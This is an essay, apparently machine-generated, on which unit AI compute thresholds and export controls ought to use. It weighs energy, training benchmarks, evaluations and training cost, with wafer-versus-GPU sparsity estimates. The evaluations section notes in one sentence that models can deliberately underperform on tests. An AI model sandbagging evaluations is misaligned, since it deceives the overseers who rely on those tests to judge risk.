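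Total energy for a training run is a more promising unit. At about 1 kilowatt per H100, 25 kilowatts per wafer and 40% utilisation, a run of $10^{25}$ dense operations would take about 7 gigawatt-hours on H100s and 11 gigawatt-hours on wafers. With the 2.63-fold benefit from sparsity, the wafers would need about 4.2 gigawatt-hours to train a model of equal quality. An energy threshold set for H100s would therefore be off by less than a factor of two in either direction for wafers. The electricity bill would also be hard to fake if the developer were the site's only user.

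However, an energy threshold would allow more computation with each generation of chips. Nvidia's B200, for example, does 2.3 times the arithmetic of an H100 for about 1.4 times the power. Developers could also save energy by running chips more slowly. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) cites an experiment on image classifiers in which operations and energy correlated well within one architecture but poorly across architectures. Energy is therefore a useful check on a count of operations, but the experiment doesn't show that it is a better measure of capability.

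For chips that keep learning in use, Kashif and colleagues also propose measuring the share of weights that change within a given period. This would not help compare a wafer with a GPU, because ordinary training changes almost every weight at each step. But it could reveal learning after a model's release, which the European count appears to leave out.

### Training a benchmark model

MLPerf Training is a modern equivalent of Bell's preferred remedy. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality on each of a set of standard tasks. Some entrants also record the energy used, an option that dates from about 2022, according to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025).

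This unit comes closest to measuring training capability. It reflects the performance lost to idle cores, slow memory and poor software, and it doesn't count zeros that make the model worse as a gain. On a dense task, the WSE-3 could train at most about 16 times as fast as the H100 at equal utilisation. If the WSE-3 could use a sparse network and the H100 had to run a dense one of the same quality, the ratio could reach 42 under the scaling law.

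The ranking of chips depends heavily on the task. Graphcore's IPU was about as fast as Nvidia's A100 on large dense matrix products and 14 times as fast on a small spiking network. A small benchmark would also overstate how well the wafer trains large models, because the benchmark's model would fit into the wafer's 44 GB of memory. Regulators would need tasks that resemble frontier training, but such tasks are expensive to run, and regulators would have to replace them as training methods changed.

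Exporters would have an unusual incentive to score badly on a benchmark. A maker could submit its chip with poorly tuned software and release better software after the sale. According to GAO, the advisers who considered Linpack for export controls in 2000 noted that changing the operating system changed the score. Industry representatives also doubted that companies would ever agree on which benchmark to use.

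### Evaluations and spending

Governor Gavin Newsom argued for testing models directly when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether regulators should look at cost and operations or at a system's actual risks. Evaluations would treat models the same whether they were trained on a wafer or a GPU. But evaluations come late, and models can deliberately underperform on them. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that evaluations can also miss dangers nobody has thought to test for.

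SB 1047 also used the cost of training, with a threshold that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives as $100 million. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, that amount would have rented enough H100s in 2024 to perform about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

Training cost can reflect the benefit of sparsity, which a count of operations cannot, but this depends on how the hardware is priced. At $1.80 per H100-hour, a wafer that does the dense work of 15.8 H100s is worth about $28 an hour. If sparsity makes it 2.63 times as useful, a customer could pay up to $75 an hour before GPUs became cheaper. A supplier with little competition would charge close to that, and the training cost would then reflect the benefit of sparsity without anyone having to count zeros. If competition kept the price near $28, an equally capable model would cost less than half as much to train, and a cost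 trigger would miss it, as a count of operations would.

Prices are easier to manipulate than operation counts. A developer that owns its chips has to choose how to spread their cost over several years, and one that invests in its supplier may get a discount. Counting a developer's total spending would make it harder to stay under a threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. It would also cover companies that spend heavily on research or on serving customers without training a frontier model.

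### The case for one simple number

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes compute thresholds as simple and clean but imprecise. That is a reasonable trade if the imprecision is small compared with a rule's other errors. Between 1993 and 2002, the MTOPS limit more than doubled every year on average because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. At that pace, a limit left unrevised for 14 months would be off by as much as the 2.63-fold error from sparsity. Updating a threshold that is several years old can therefore improve a rule more than correcting a slightly wrong unit.

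More elaborate formulas have also had problems. Before adopting APP, the bureau considered adding memory and interconnect speeds, but found that the alternatives were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. In 2022 it added interconnect speed to its criteria for controlling AI chips, and Nvidia had to change only that specification to sell the A800. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none and gave everyone a common standard.

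A measure can be too simple, though. Advisers in 2000 considered controlling computers by counting their processors, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. The WSE-3 would count as either one processor or 900,000, depending on the definition. APP was also too simple, and it became useless for AI once developers stopped needing 64-bit arithmetic.

A better unit would not have stopped the clusters of the 1990s either. Their builders used machines that were individually below the limit, and the rules did not add them together. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a clear improvement because it does add chips together, but a large cluster of slowed GC200s would escape it much as the earlier clusters escaped CTP. The bureau could close that gap by changing which chips the rule adds up, without replacing TPP.

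The more complicated measures are probably most useful as a check on the simple one. If a laboratory trained the same benchmark model on each new architecture, with whatever sparsity suited it, the bureau could compare the result with the chip's TPP. If the WSE-3 trained the model 42 times as fast as the H100, instead of 16, the bureau would have reason to lower the limit for wafers. A much larger lead would be a reason to replace the unit, and a yearly test could reveal it years before complaints accumulated.
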